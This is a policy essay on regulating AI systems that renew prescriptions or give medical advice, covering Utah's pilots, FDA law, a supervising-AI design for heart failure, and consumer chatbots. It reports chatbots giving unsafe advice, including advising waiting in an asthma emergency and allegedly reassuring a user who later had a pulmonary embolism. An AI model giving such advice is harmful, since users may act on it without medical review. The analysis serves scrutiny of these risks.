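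The staff nevertheless decided against requiring full medical records. They argued that doctors who cover for a colleague often approve renewals with little review, and that pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber. About 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so the requirement would exclude many of the people the pilot is supposed to help. The staff recommended that Doctronic ask patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note the reason if they decline.

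The comparison with hurried doctors is fair, but it supports only the claim that the software may be no worse than a poor version of ordinary care. An emergency refill is also temporary, usually for 30 days in Utah, while Doctronic could become a patient's normal source of medicine.

The memorandum also proposed extra checks for riskier drugs. For the blood thinner apixaban, the software would ask about bleeding before every refill, and the patient would see a doctor at around 90 days and twice a year after that. The state has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can also cause them, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

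### Published results

After about three months, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Using a published risk scale, Doctronic rated its software's disagreements with doctors as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential weaknesses, though the office thought ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

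The state later released five months of results, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information, such as a laboratory result | 65 |
| Send to a doctor | Agreed | 193 |
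| Send to a doctor | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

The 65 requests in the second row matter most. Doctors declined to renew these prescriptions on the information the software had collected, and in the final phase, the pharmacy would already have received the order. Many of those patients would probably have been fine, since a doctor may ask for a blood test that turns out to be normal. But doctors disagreed with 9% of the software's renewals, a high rate for a system that may soon work alone.

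The doctors also worked from the information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new heart drug, the software and the doctor could both approve a dangerous combination, and the state would count the case as agreement. TechTarget gives no case numbers, so the margin of error is unknown.

### What 250 cases can prove

Suppose doctors had found no errors in 250 renewals. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of 250 correct renewals in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%. A perfect record is therefore still compatible with an error rate that high. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same figure (3 ÷ 250 = 1.2%). At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 errors.

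The calculation assumes that doctors notice every error. If they catch only 60%, as with version B in the previous section, a clean record is consistent with a true error rate of about 2%.

Utah now counts 250 cases in each group of drugs, which helps considerably, but the groups are broad. The original list has more than 40 entries under cardiovascular drugs, so 250 cases would average about six per entry, and patients would request the popular drugs far more often than the others. Reviewers could finish the phase without seeing any renewals of the riskiest drug in the group.

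Doctronic's own evidence for its software came from 500 urgent-care cases, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The plans disagreed in four cases, so the true disagreement rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.0%. The company's two founders were among the researchers.

Matching plans may be weak evidence that either the software or the clinician understood the case, which is a bigger problem than the figure's precision. In the same 500 cases, the software's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's only 81% of the time. Plans can match when diagnoses differ if several illnesses call for much the same advice, such as rest, fluids and a painkiller. Agreement also doesn't show that a plan was right. When company reviewers looked at the cases with different diagnoses, they preferred the software's in 36.1% of them, so they thought the clinician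 had sometimes been wrong.

Urgent care also requires different skills from renewing prescriptions. In urgent care, a patient describes a new problem, such as a sore throat, and the clinician decides what to do about it that day. The difficult part of a renewal is noticing that something has changed since the last one, because a patient taking a blood pressure drug may feel well while their kidneys deteriorate. A set of single urgent visits contains almost no information about such changes.

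### The October 2026 expansion

Utah approved software that can start a treatment while the argument over renewals continued. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's app, which went live on 5 October, examines photographs of a patient's face, grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. The pilot accepts only adults with mild to moderate acne. According to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*, it excludes pregnant patients, and the company must report adverse events within 24 hours.

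Two more companies joined that month. August AI plans to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions, and Expect Fitness offers pelvic-floor therapy. All three new pilots could eventually provide care without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). An earlier participant, Legion Health, renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs such as antidepressants and passes the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

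| Pilot | Doctor approves beforehand | Doctor checks afterwards | Final phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 prescriptions in each drug group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% a month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests, with agreement above 98% | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% a month |

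The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has published a numerical standard that Legion must meet, and a 91% agreement rate would clearly fail it. Doctronic's signed agreement names what the company must measure but sets no passing score.

Even Legion's first threshold is fairly low. It requires agreement above 98% in 250 cases, which allows up to four disagreements. A system that doctors would disagree with 3% of the time has about a one in eight chance of passing. It would almost certainly fail the next phase, but by then up to 1,000 patients would have received their drugs.

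A hundred reviewed patients is a very small number for Nolla, because its true error rate could still be about 3% even if the reviews found no errors. That risk is easier to accept for acne creams, whose usual side effects are redness and peeling. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews, so the April dispute changed how the state works.

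### State licensing and federal device law

Software that prescribes could fall under both state licensing and federal device law, and state and federal regulators each have some reason to leave oversight to the other.

Doctronic's executives regard their software as part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. They declined to tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, told Politico that the state would take care of its own authority and "the FDA is going to figure out what it's going to figure out".

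At the launch, the FDA told Politico that the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In August, the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI gave prescribing a drug as an example of a fully autonomous device function. The paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that prescribing software is outside the FDA's purview.

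Doctronic's software appears to be a device under the FDA's published criteria. It deals directly with patients and takes an action, either of which disqualifies it from the exemption for clinical decision support. Utah can't waive federal law, so the company probably depends on the FDA choosing not to enforce it. Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the FDA, told Politico that the agency might defer to the state, as it has over medical marijuana, or might later require the company to comply.

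If the FDA had reviewed the software, its specialists would have examined the testing before launch and could have demanded more. Utah asked outside clinicians to review the plan and says that independent evaluators will vet new proposals, but a small state office can't easily replace a federal agency that has reviewed thousands of devices. The best argument for leaving review to Utah is that one state can try something on a limited scale and publish the results, which a national authorization would not do.

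Federal law is also why each prescription still carries a doctor's name. A pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the order of a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would end the uncertainty by letting AI count as such a practitioner if both the state and the FDA had authorized it. The bill went to a House committee, appears not to have come to a vote, and will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

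Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let AI companies obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to Hooper Lundy. It also appears to be stalled.

The Associated Press found that Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI companies, and that legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services. Illinois, by contrast, enacted a law in August 2025 that bars AI from conducting psychotherapy or making therapeutic decisions by itself. A licensed professional must review and approve any treatment plan it writes. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000. Therapists may still use AI for notes and scheduling.

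The Illinois law protects people from chatbots posing as therapists, but it would also apply to a system that had outperformed therapists in a large trial. Utah's approach can respond to such evidence, but it exposes patients to risk while the evidence is being collected.

### Heart failure and a supervising AI

In January 2026 ARPA-H, a US federal agency that funds high-risk health research, announced a more ambitious programme called ADVOCATE. It aims to develop and obtain FDA authorization for an AI agent that provides round-the-clock care to people with heart failure and other heart disease, including by adjusting their drugs. A second AI would supervise the first and watch for unsafe behaviour. Health systems would test both in practice.

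Heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, falls between insulin dosing and general prescribing in how much patients can monitor at home. They can measure their weight and blood pressure every day, and a sudden weight gain often means that fluid is building up. But several of the drugs affect kidney function and potassium levels, which have to be checked with a blood test.

There is good evidence that delay harms these patients. In the STRONG-HF trial, published in *The Lancet* in 2022, doctors quickly raised the doses of standard drugs for about half of 1,078 patients who had been in hospital with heart failure. Within six months, 15.2% of that half had died or returned to hospital with heart failure, compared with 23.3% of patients under usual care. Few health systems have the staff to do this for everyone, so software that did it could save lives. But the patients in the trial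 also had frequent examinations and blood tests, so an agent that raised doses without these checks would be providing a different treatment from the one tested.

A supervising AI could check every decision immediately, which no doctor could do. Its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the AI it supervises. If the first AI makes 10,000 changes to patients' drugs and 200 are wrong, a supervisor that catches 90% of errors would miss 20. But if half the errors come from a gap in knowledge that both AIs share, and the supervisor catches only 10% of those, it would miss 90 of the shared errors and 10 of the others, for a total of 100.

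The obvious remedy is to build the supervisor from a different model with different training data. Simple rules would also help. A program can block any dose increase without a recent potassium result, whatever the patient's overall condition, and it can't share a language model's mistaken assumptions.

### Autonomous surgery

Most surgical robots have little autonomy. In a 2024 review, Audrey Lee and colleagues examined 49 robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and 2023, and put 86% at the lowest level of autonomy, at which the surgeon controls the movements and the robot only assists. Three robots reached the highest level found in the review, at which a surgeon must still choose or approve the plan. Some orthopaedic robots, for example, cut bone by themselves along a path that the surgeon has approved, while the surgeon stands by to stop them.

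Bone suits this approach because it is rigid, so a scan taken before the operation stays accurate during it. Soft tissue moves and bleeds. In 2022 a team at Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot had stitched together the intestines of four living pigs with little human help. In 2025 another Hopkins team described a robot that had learned from videos of surgeons. It completed the 17 steps of clipping and cutting a gallbladder's duct and artery on all eight pig organs it tried, though more slowly than a surgeon.

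The second robot corrected its own mistakes as it worked, which older machines following a fixed path could not do. But the organs came from dead animals, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing, and eight successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of about 31%. The technique may improve quickly, but these experiments don't justify removing a surgeon from an operation on a person.

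### What to show before removing sign-off

The best argument for removing sign-off is that waiting for it harms patients. Utah's memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year in connection with not taking their medicines as prescribed. That figure includes people who forget, can't afford the drug or dislike its side effects, and faster renewals would do little for most of them. But someone who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor for two months is at real risk. Clinician review, though it protects other patients from the software's errors, doesn't help people who never get an appointment.

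The argument justifies faster access more clearly than it justifies removing the doctor. In Doctronic's first phase, patients could apply at any hour and a doctor still approved the result, so the only benefit of the later phases is the additional time saved.

Suppose that for every 1,000 renewal requests, waiting for the doctor causes 20 patients to miss a week of treatment, and the doctor stops 10 wrong renewals. Removing the doctor helps overall only if a wrong renewal does less than twice as much harm as a missed week. For an allergy tablet, neither matters much. For a blood thinner, a missed week could cause a stroke and a wrong renewal could cause a haemorrhage, so it isn't obvious which is worse. If the company hired enough doctors to answer within an hour, the number of missed weeks might fall to nearly zero, and removing the doctor would then have little benefit.

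A regulator should first ask for a comparison with prompt review by a doctor, preferably in a randomized trial. Utah could randomly assign eligible requests to go straight to the pharmacy or to wait for a doctor, then compare missed doses, emergency visits and deaths. The state's signed agreement with Doctronic doesn't include this comparison, so the pilot may produce plenty of data on how often doctors agree with the system without answering the question the state wanted to settle.

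The number of test cases should depend on how much harm an error could cause. For acne creams, a regulator might accept evidence that serious errors are rarer than 1 in 100, which takes about 300 cases without a serious error. For blood thinners, 1 in 1,000 seems more appropriate, which takes about 3,000 such cases. Doctors should judge the cases using the patient's full record and before they see the software's answer, because otherwise they will repeat its mistakes.

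The system also needs the facts its decision depends on. If a drug is safe only when potassium is normal, the software should be unable to renew the prescription without a recent potassium result. A fixed rule outside the model should enforce this, just as an insulin pump's dose limit applies whatever the algorithm predicts.

When software acts without a clinician's approval, someone still has to detect its errors. An insulin pump gets a new glucose reading in five minutes, but Doctronic may hear nothing from a patient for 90 days after renewing a prescription. The company could contact patients after a week and check hospital records for bad outcomes. If it can't detect harm, it should keep having a doctor approve each renewal, because reviewing a monthly sample of 5–10% would miss most rare errors. Any change to the underlying model should also return the system to an earlier phase, at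 least briefly.

Version C of the sepsis system, which orders the antibiotic itself, would fail most of these tests, because its errors are serious, slow to appear and hard to reverse. But delay is more dangerous in sepsis than in almost any other condition, so patients could die under a total ban if the only doctor is in another emergency. A narrower design might be acceptable after a trial. The software would alert the doctor, wait perhaps 20 minutes, check for allergies, and then order a single first dose from a short list the hospital had approved. A nurse would still have to give the drug and could refuse to, and a doctor would choose every later dose.

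## Treatment plans from consumer chatbots

A nurse could refuse to give a drug that version C of the sepsis system ordered by itself, but someone who gets a treatment plan from a general-purpose chatbot can follow it at home without any professional knowing. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week (Nguyen, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health amidst regulatory concerns*). Many only want a test result explained, but anyone who asks for a diet, a supplement or a dose can usually get a recommendation.

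The plans can also draw on a user's own health data. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and Anthropic launched Claude for Healthcare. National Law Review's *Health Care Without the Hospital* explains that both let users connect their medical records and data from wellness apps. A chatbot might therefore have more information about a user's kidney function than the software that renews prescriptions in Utah.

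### Why the four checks don't apply

Ethics boards review research, and a person who tries a remedy on themselves usually isn't doing research. A chatbot company might learn a lot about health advice by changing its model and observing how users respond, but federal ethics rules generally don't cover privately funded work on a product that isn't a medical device.

Whether a chatbot is reviewed before sale depends largely on the purpose its maker states. According to National Law Review, OpenAI states in its terms that ChatGPT Health isn't meant for diagnosing or treating illness. Software for patients can't use the exemption for clinical decision support, so this disclaimer is a large part of why the product avoids FDA review. European device law also starts from the maker's stated purpose.

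The disclaimer isn't conclusive, since the FDA can infer a product's purpose from its design and marketing. A service that reads someone's medical records and suggests what to do next looks a lot like a medical device. But the agency has shown little interest in regulating such services as devices. In January 2026 Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said of tools like ChatGPT and Google that "we're not going to outrun that lion", according to Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*. He added that the agency would still guard against major safety concerns.

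A hospital can approve a chatbot for its staff, but it cannot control which ones patients use at home. No clinician signs off on the treatment plans these chatbots give patients, so the user is the only reviewer. Users have time to think and full authority to refuse, and they know how they feel, but they usually lack the medical knowledge to recognise a bad plan.

Pharmacists remain a partial barrier because prescription drugs require a licensed practitioner's order. That requirement doesn't cover supplements, foods or chemicals sold for other purposes. It also can't prevent harm from a plan to stop taking a medicine or to wait another week before seeing a doctor.

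### The bromide case

The best-documented injury involves a 60-year-old man who went to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) reports that he became increasingly paranoid, hallucinated and tried to escape. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. Bromide was once a common sedative, and too much of it can cause psychosis.

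The man had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and decided to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months. He improved over three weeks in hospital and was still stable without antipsychotic drugs two weeks after he left.

The report leaves little doubt that the patient had bromide poisoning, because his blood bromide level, symptoms and recovery all fit. The evidence for the chatbot's part is much weaker. The doctors had no record of the conversation, so they relied on what the patient told them as he recovered. He said he had read that bromide could replace chloride, and the doctors thought the chatbot's answer probably concerned some other purpose, such as cleaning.

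If he asked a general question about chemistry, ChatGPT may have answered it correctly and he may have misapplied the answer. A chatbot that asked why he wanted to know could have prevented that misunderstanding. If he said he wanted something to eat, the answer was dangerous and would point to a deeper fault in the model.

The doctors asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride. The reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about the purpose. This makes the man's account plausible, but it doesn't show what he saw, and the model is now very old.

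A single case also can't show how often chatbots hurt people, or whether he would have found the same idea through a search engine. Ta Nea's *«ChatGPT μου έσωσες τη ζωή!»* (2026), a Greek news report drawing on NPR, describes a case in which a chatbot seems to have helped. Bethany Crystal, a New York consultant, noticed red spots on her legs, and ChatGPT urged her to seek care immediately. Doctors found a rare disorder that dangerously lowers the blood's platelet count. She said she might not have gone in time otherwise.

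### Chatbots tested alone

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), a physician-led team put 222 primary care questions to four chatbots and graded the 888 answers. The share of unsafe answers ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for GPT-4o and Llama. Including answers with lesser problems, the share ranged from 21.6% for Claude to 43.2% for Llama.

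Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health on 60 invented cases from 21 medical specialties. Three doctors decided how urgent each case was. The product handled obvious emergencies such as strokes well, but underestimated the urgency of more than half of the cases that needed immediate care, according to the Bulgarian report *ChatGPT подценява сериозни здравни рискове* from Darik News. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure but still advised waiting.

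The researchers chose the mix of obvious and subtle cases, and nobody knows what mix real users bring, so that figure doesn't mean ChatGPT Health misjudges half of the emergencies people bring to it. OpenAI can also change the model at any time. But the asthma answer is worrying whatever the overall rate, because the software had identified the danger and still gave the wrong advice.

### People using chatbots

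A chatbot that does well when given a complete case description may still be of little help to someone who leaves out a symptom. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Each participant imagined having the symptoms in up to two of ten scenarios, named conditions that might explain them, and chose a level of care, from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the comparison group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

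| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Less than 34.5% | Less than 44.2% |
| Comparison group | Better than people using the models | No significant difference from people using the models |

The models did worse at choosing a level of care than at naming a condition, even when tested without human users. For someone at home, choosing the right level of care may matter more.

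The transcripts help explain why people did much worse than the models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with more than 90% when they received the full scenario. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered about two conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, and the users' final choices were correct only slightly more often.

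The wording of a question could also change the answer. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The study's participants weren't ill, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at drawing out missing symptoms. But Bean and colleagues found that scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model, so better models haven't necessarily solved the problem. When the researchers replaced the participants with language models, these simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real people did.

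In the British study, the alternative to a chatbot was often the National Health Service's website, which worked at least as well. This complicates the argument that chatbots help people who would otherwise go without advice. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, said in AP's *What to know before asking an AI chatbot for health advice* (2026) that "the alternative often is nothing, or the patient winging it". I expect chatbots to compare better where people have no such website in their own language.

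None of these studies followed people who carried out a chatbot's treatment plan. They show how often the advice or the user's decision was wrong, but not how many people were harmed or got better.

### The developers' safeguards

OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services to provide tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The rule makes sense for a business that sells advice to patients, but it is harder to apply to ChatGPT's own users, who can get advice about themselves with no professional present. OpenAI said at the time that ChatGPT would continue to help people understand health information.

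Anthropic's usage policy, as revised in September 2025, requires companies that use Claude to give consumers medical guidance to have a qualified professional review the content first and to disclose that they use AI. General wellness advice, such as tips on sleep or exercise, is exempt. The requirements don't cover people who ask Claude directly about their own illness, though Anthropic directs them to health professionals for personal guidance.

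OpenAI sells a separate product to health organisations. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* quotes terms under which they should verify its information and use independent judgment "without relying primarily or solely on the output". This wording closely resembles the condition in the US exemption for clinical decision support. Following these terms takes training that a person at home usually doesn't have.

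OpenAI built HealthBench, a test made up of 5,000 health conversations with grading criteria written by 262 doctors. Unlike an exam question, it can check whether a model asks for missing facts or recognises an emergency. But it grades the model's reply, not what a person does afterwards, so a high score doesn't rule out the problem that the British study found.

The developers mostly check compliance themselves. They can cut off a business customer that breaks the rules, but no outside body routinely inspects whether they do so, or whether their chatbots give advice that their disclaimers say the chatbots aren't meant to give. Sara Geoghegan of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, said that ChatGPT is "only bound by its own disclosures and promises", according to Futurism's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Health, Which Ingests Your Entire Medical Records*. OpenAI and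 Anthropic promise not to train models on users' health data, but HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, doesn't apply to companies that design chatbots. Geoghegan was discussing privacy, but her point applies to medical safeguards too.

### Self-experimentation

A chatbot can also suggest substances that no regulator has approved for anyone. US law mostly controls the people who supply them or give them to others:

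| Activity | Usual position in US law |
|---|---|
| Selling an unapproved drug or gene therapy for human use | Illegal, with exceptions such as authorized trials and some pharmacy compounding |
| Dispensing a prescription drug | Requires an order from a licensed practitioner |
| Treating another person | Requires a licence if it amounts to practising medicine, though many states exempt family remedies |
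| Possessing a controlled drug without a prescription | A crime |
| Taking an unapproved substance that isn't controlled | Generally not a crime |

People get around the sales rules with peptides, short chains of amino acids that some inject in the hope of healing injuries or losing weight. Online sellers often label the vials "for research use only". In December 2024 the FDA warned several sellers that their websites showed the products were meant for people, despite the labels. The agency looked past the disclaimers in those cases, but it has not done so with chatbots.

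Even good advice about an unapproved peptide may be dangerous, because the vial may be contaminated or contain a different amount than the label states. A chatbot can calculate an injection correctly from the label and still tell someone to inject far too much.

The FDA said in 2017 that selling do-it-yourself gene-based kits for self-administration was illegal. The biohacker Josiah Zayner had recently injected himself with gene-editing material in public. California has since required sellers of such kits to warn buyers not to use them on themselves, but a buyer who ignores the warning doesn't break that law. AI could make these experiments easier by suggesting a sequence or explaining a laboratory step, though an amateur would still struggle to get the material into enough of the right cells.

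There are good reasons not to punish people who experiment on themselves. Adults can refuse treatment or take up dangerous sports, and self-experiments have occasionally advanced medicine. In 1984 Barry Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium he suspected of causing stomach disease, and later shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Punishment could also discourage people from telling doctors what they have taken. The man with bromide poisoning at first reported taking no medicines or supplements, even without a threat of prosecution. But the argument from personal freedom doesn't cover experiments on children or with modified microbes that could infect other people.

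### What governments could do

The FDA could treat a chatbot as a medical device because the company that makes it knows that people use it to choose treatments. The company would then have to get authorization or stop answering questions about treatment. Refusing would be far cheaper, so people could lose useful explanations of test results along with the bad treatment plans.

The agency could instead regulate only dedicated health products that read medical records and recommend a treatment. That would preserve more access, but it might encourage companies to stop their products from reading records, leaving people with less informed advice from an ordinary chatbot. A workable rule would have to cover specific functions, such as calculating a prescription dose, in any product that offers them.

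California and New York already require companion chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. A similar duty could require chatbots to refer users to medical care when they report symptoms such as chest pain or difficulty breathing. The chatbot could still answer the question, so users would lose little information.

The drawback of this duty would be false alarms. If few of the people who ask about symptoms need emergency care, most warnings could be wrong even from a fairly accurate chatbot, as with version B's proposals on the general wards. Users would soon learn to ignore them. The duty should therefore apply only to a short list of dangerous symptoms, and the chatbot should ask follow-up questions before giving a warning if there is time. The duty would help in cases like the asthma scenario, where the model recognised the danger, but not in cases where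 the model missed it.

Under consumer-protection law, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can act against misleading claims. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. Since January 2026, California has barred AI systems from implying that they hold a health care licence. Enforcing such rules deprives the public of almost no useful information, but a chatbot that is correctly presented as software can still recommend the wrong drug.

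**Liability for harm.** In July 2026 Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI for negligence and for selling a defective product, among other claims. According to Legal Newsline's *Pastor says ChatGPT medical advice nearly killed him*, he alleges that GPT-4o told him he was safe despite repeated dizziness and encouraged him to spend weeks recovering in a recliner. He then had a massive blood clot in his lungs, which doctors thought was probably caused by moving so little. OpenAI says its chatbot isn't intended to replace medical professionals, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*.

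These are only allegations, but a lawsuit can produce evidence that a case report can't. A court could examine the full conversations, which would show what Winters told the chatbot and whether it ever urged him to see a doctor. He would still have to prove that different advice would have changed what he did.

He also wants the court to suspend OpenAI's consumer health products until independent auditors certify them as safe. That would protect some users but cut off others who have nowhere better to ask. Awarding damages only for carelessness would restrict access less than a suspension or automatic liability for every wrong answer. A company accused of carelessness could defend itself by showing that it had tested its chatbot with ordinary people and fixed the dangerous failures it found, which would be a much stronger defence than high scores on medical exams.
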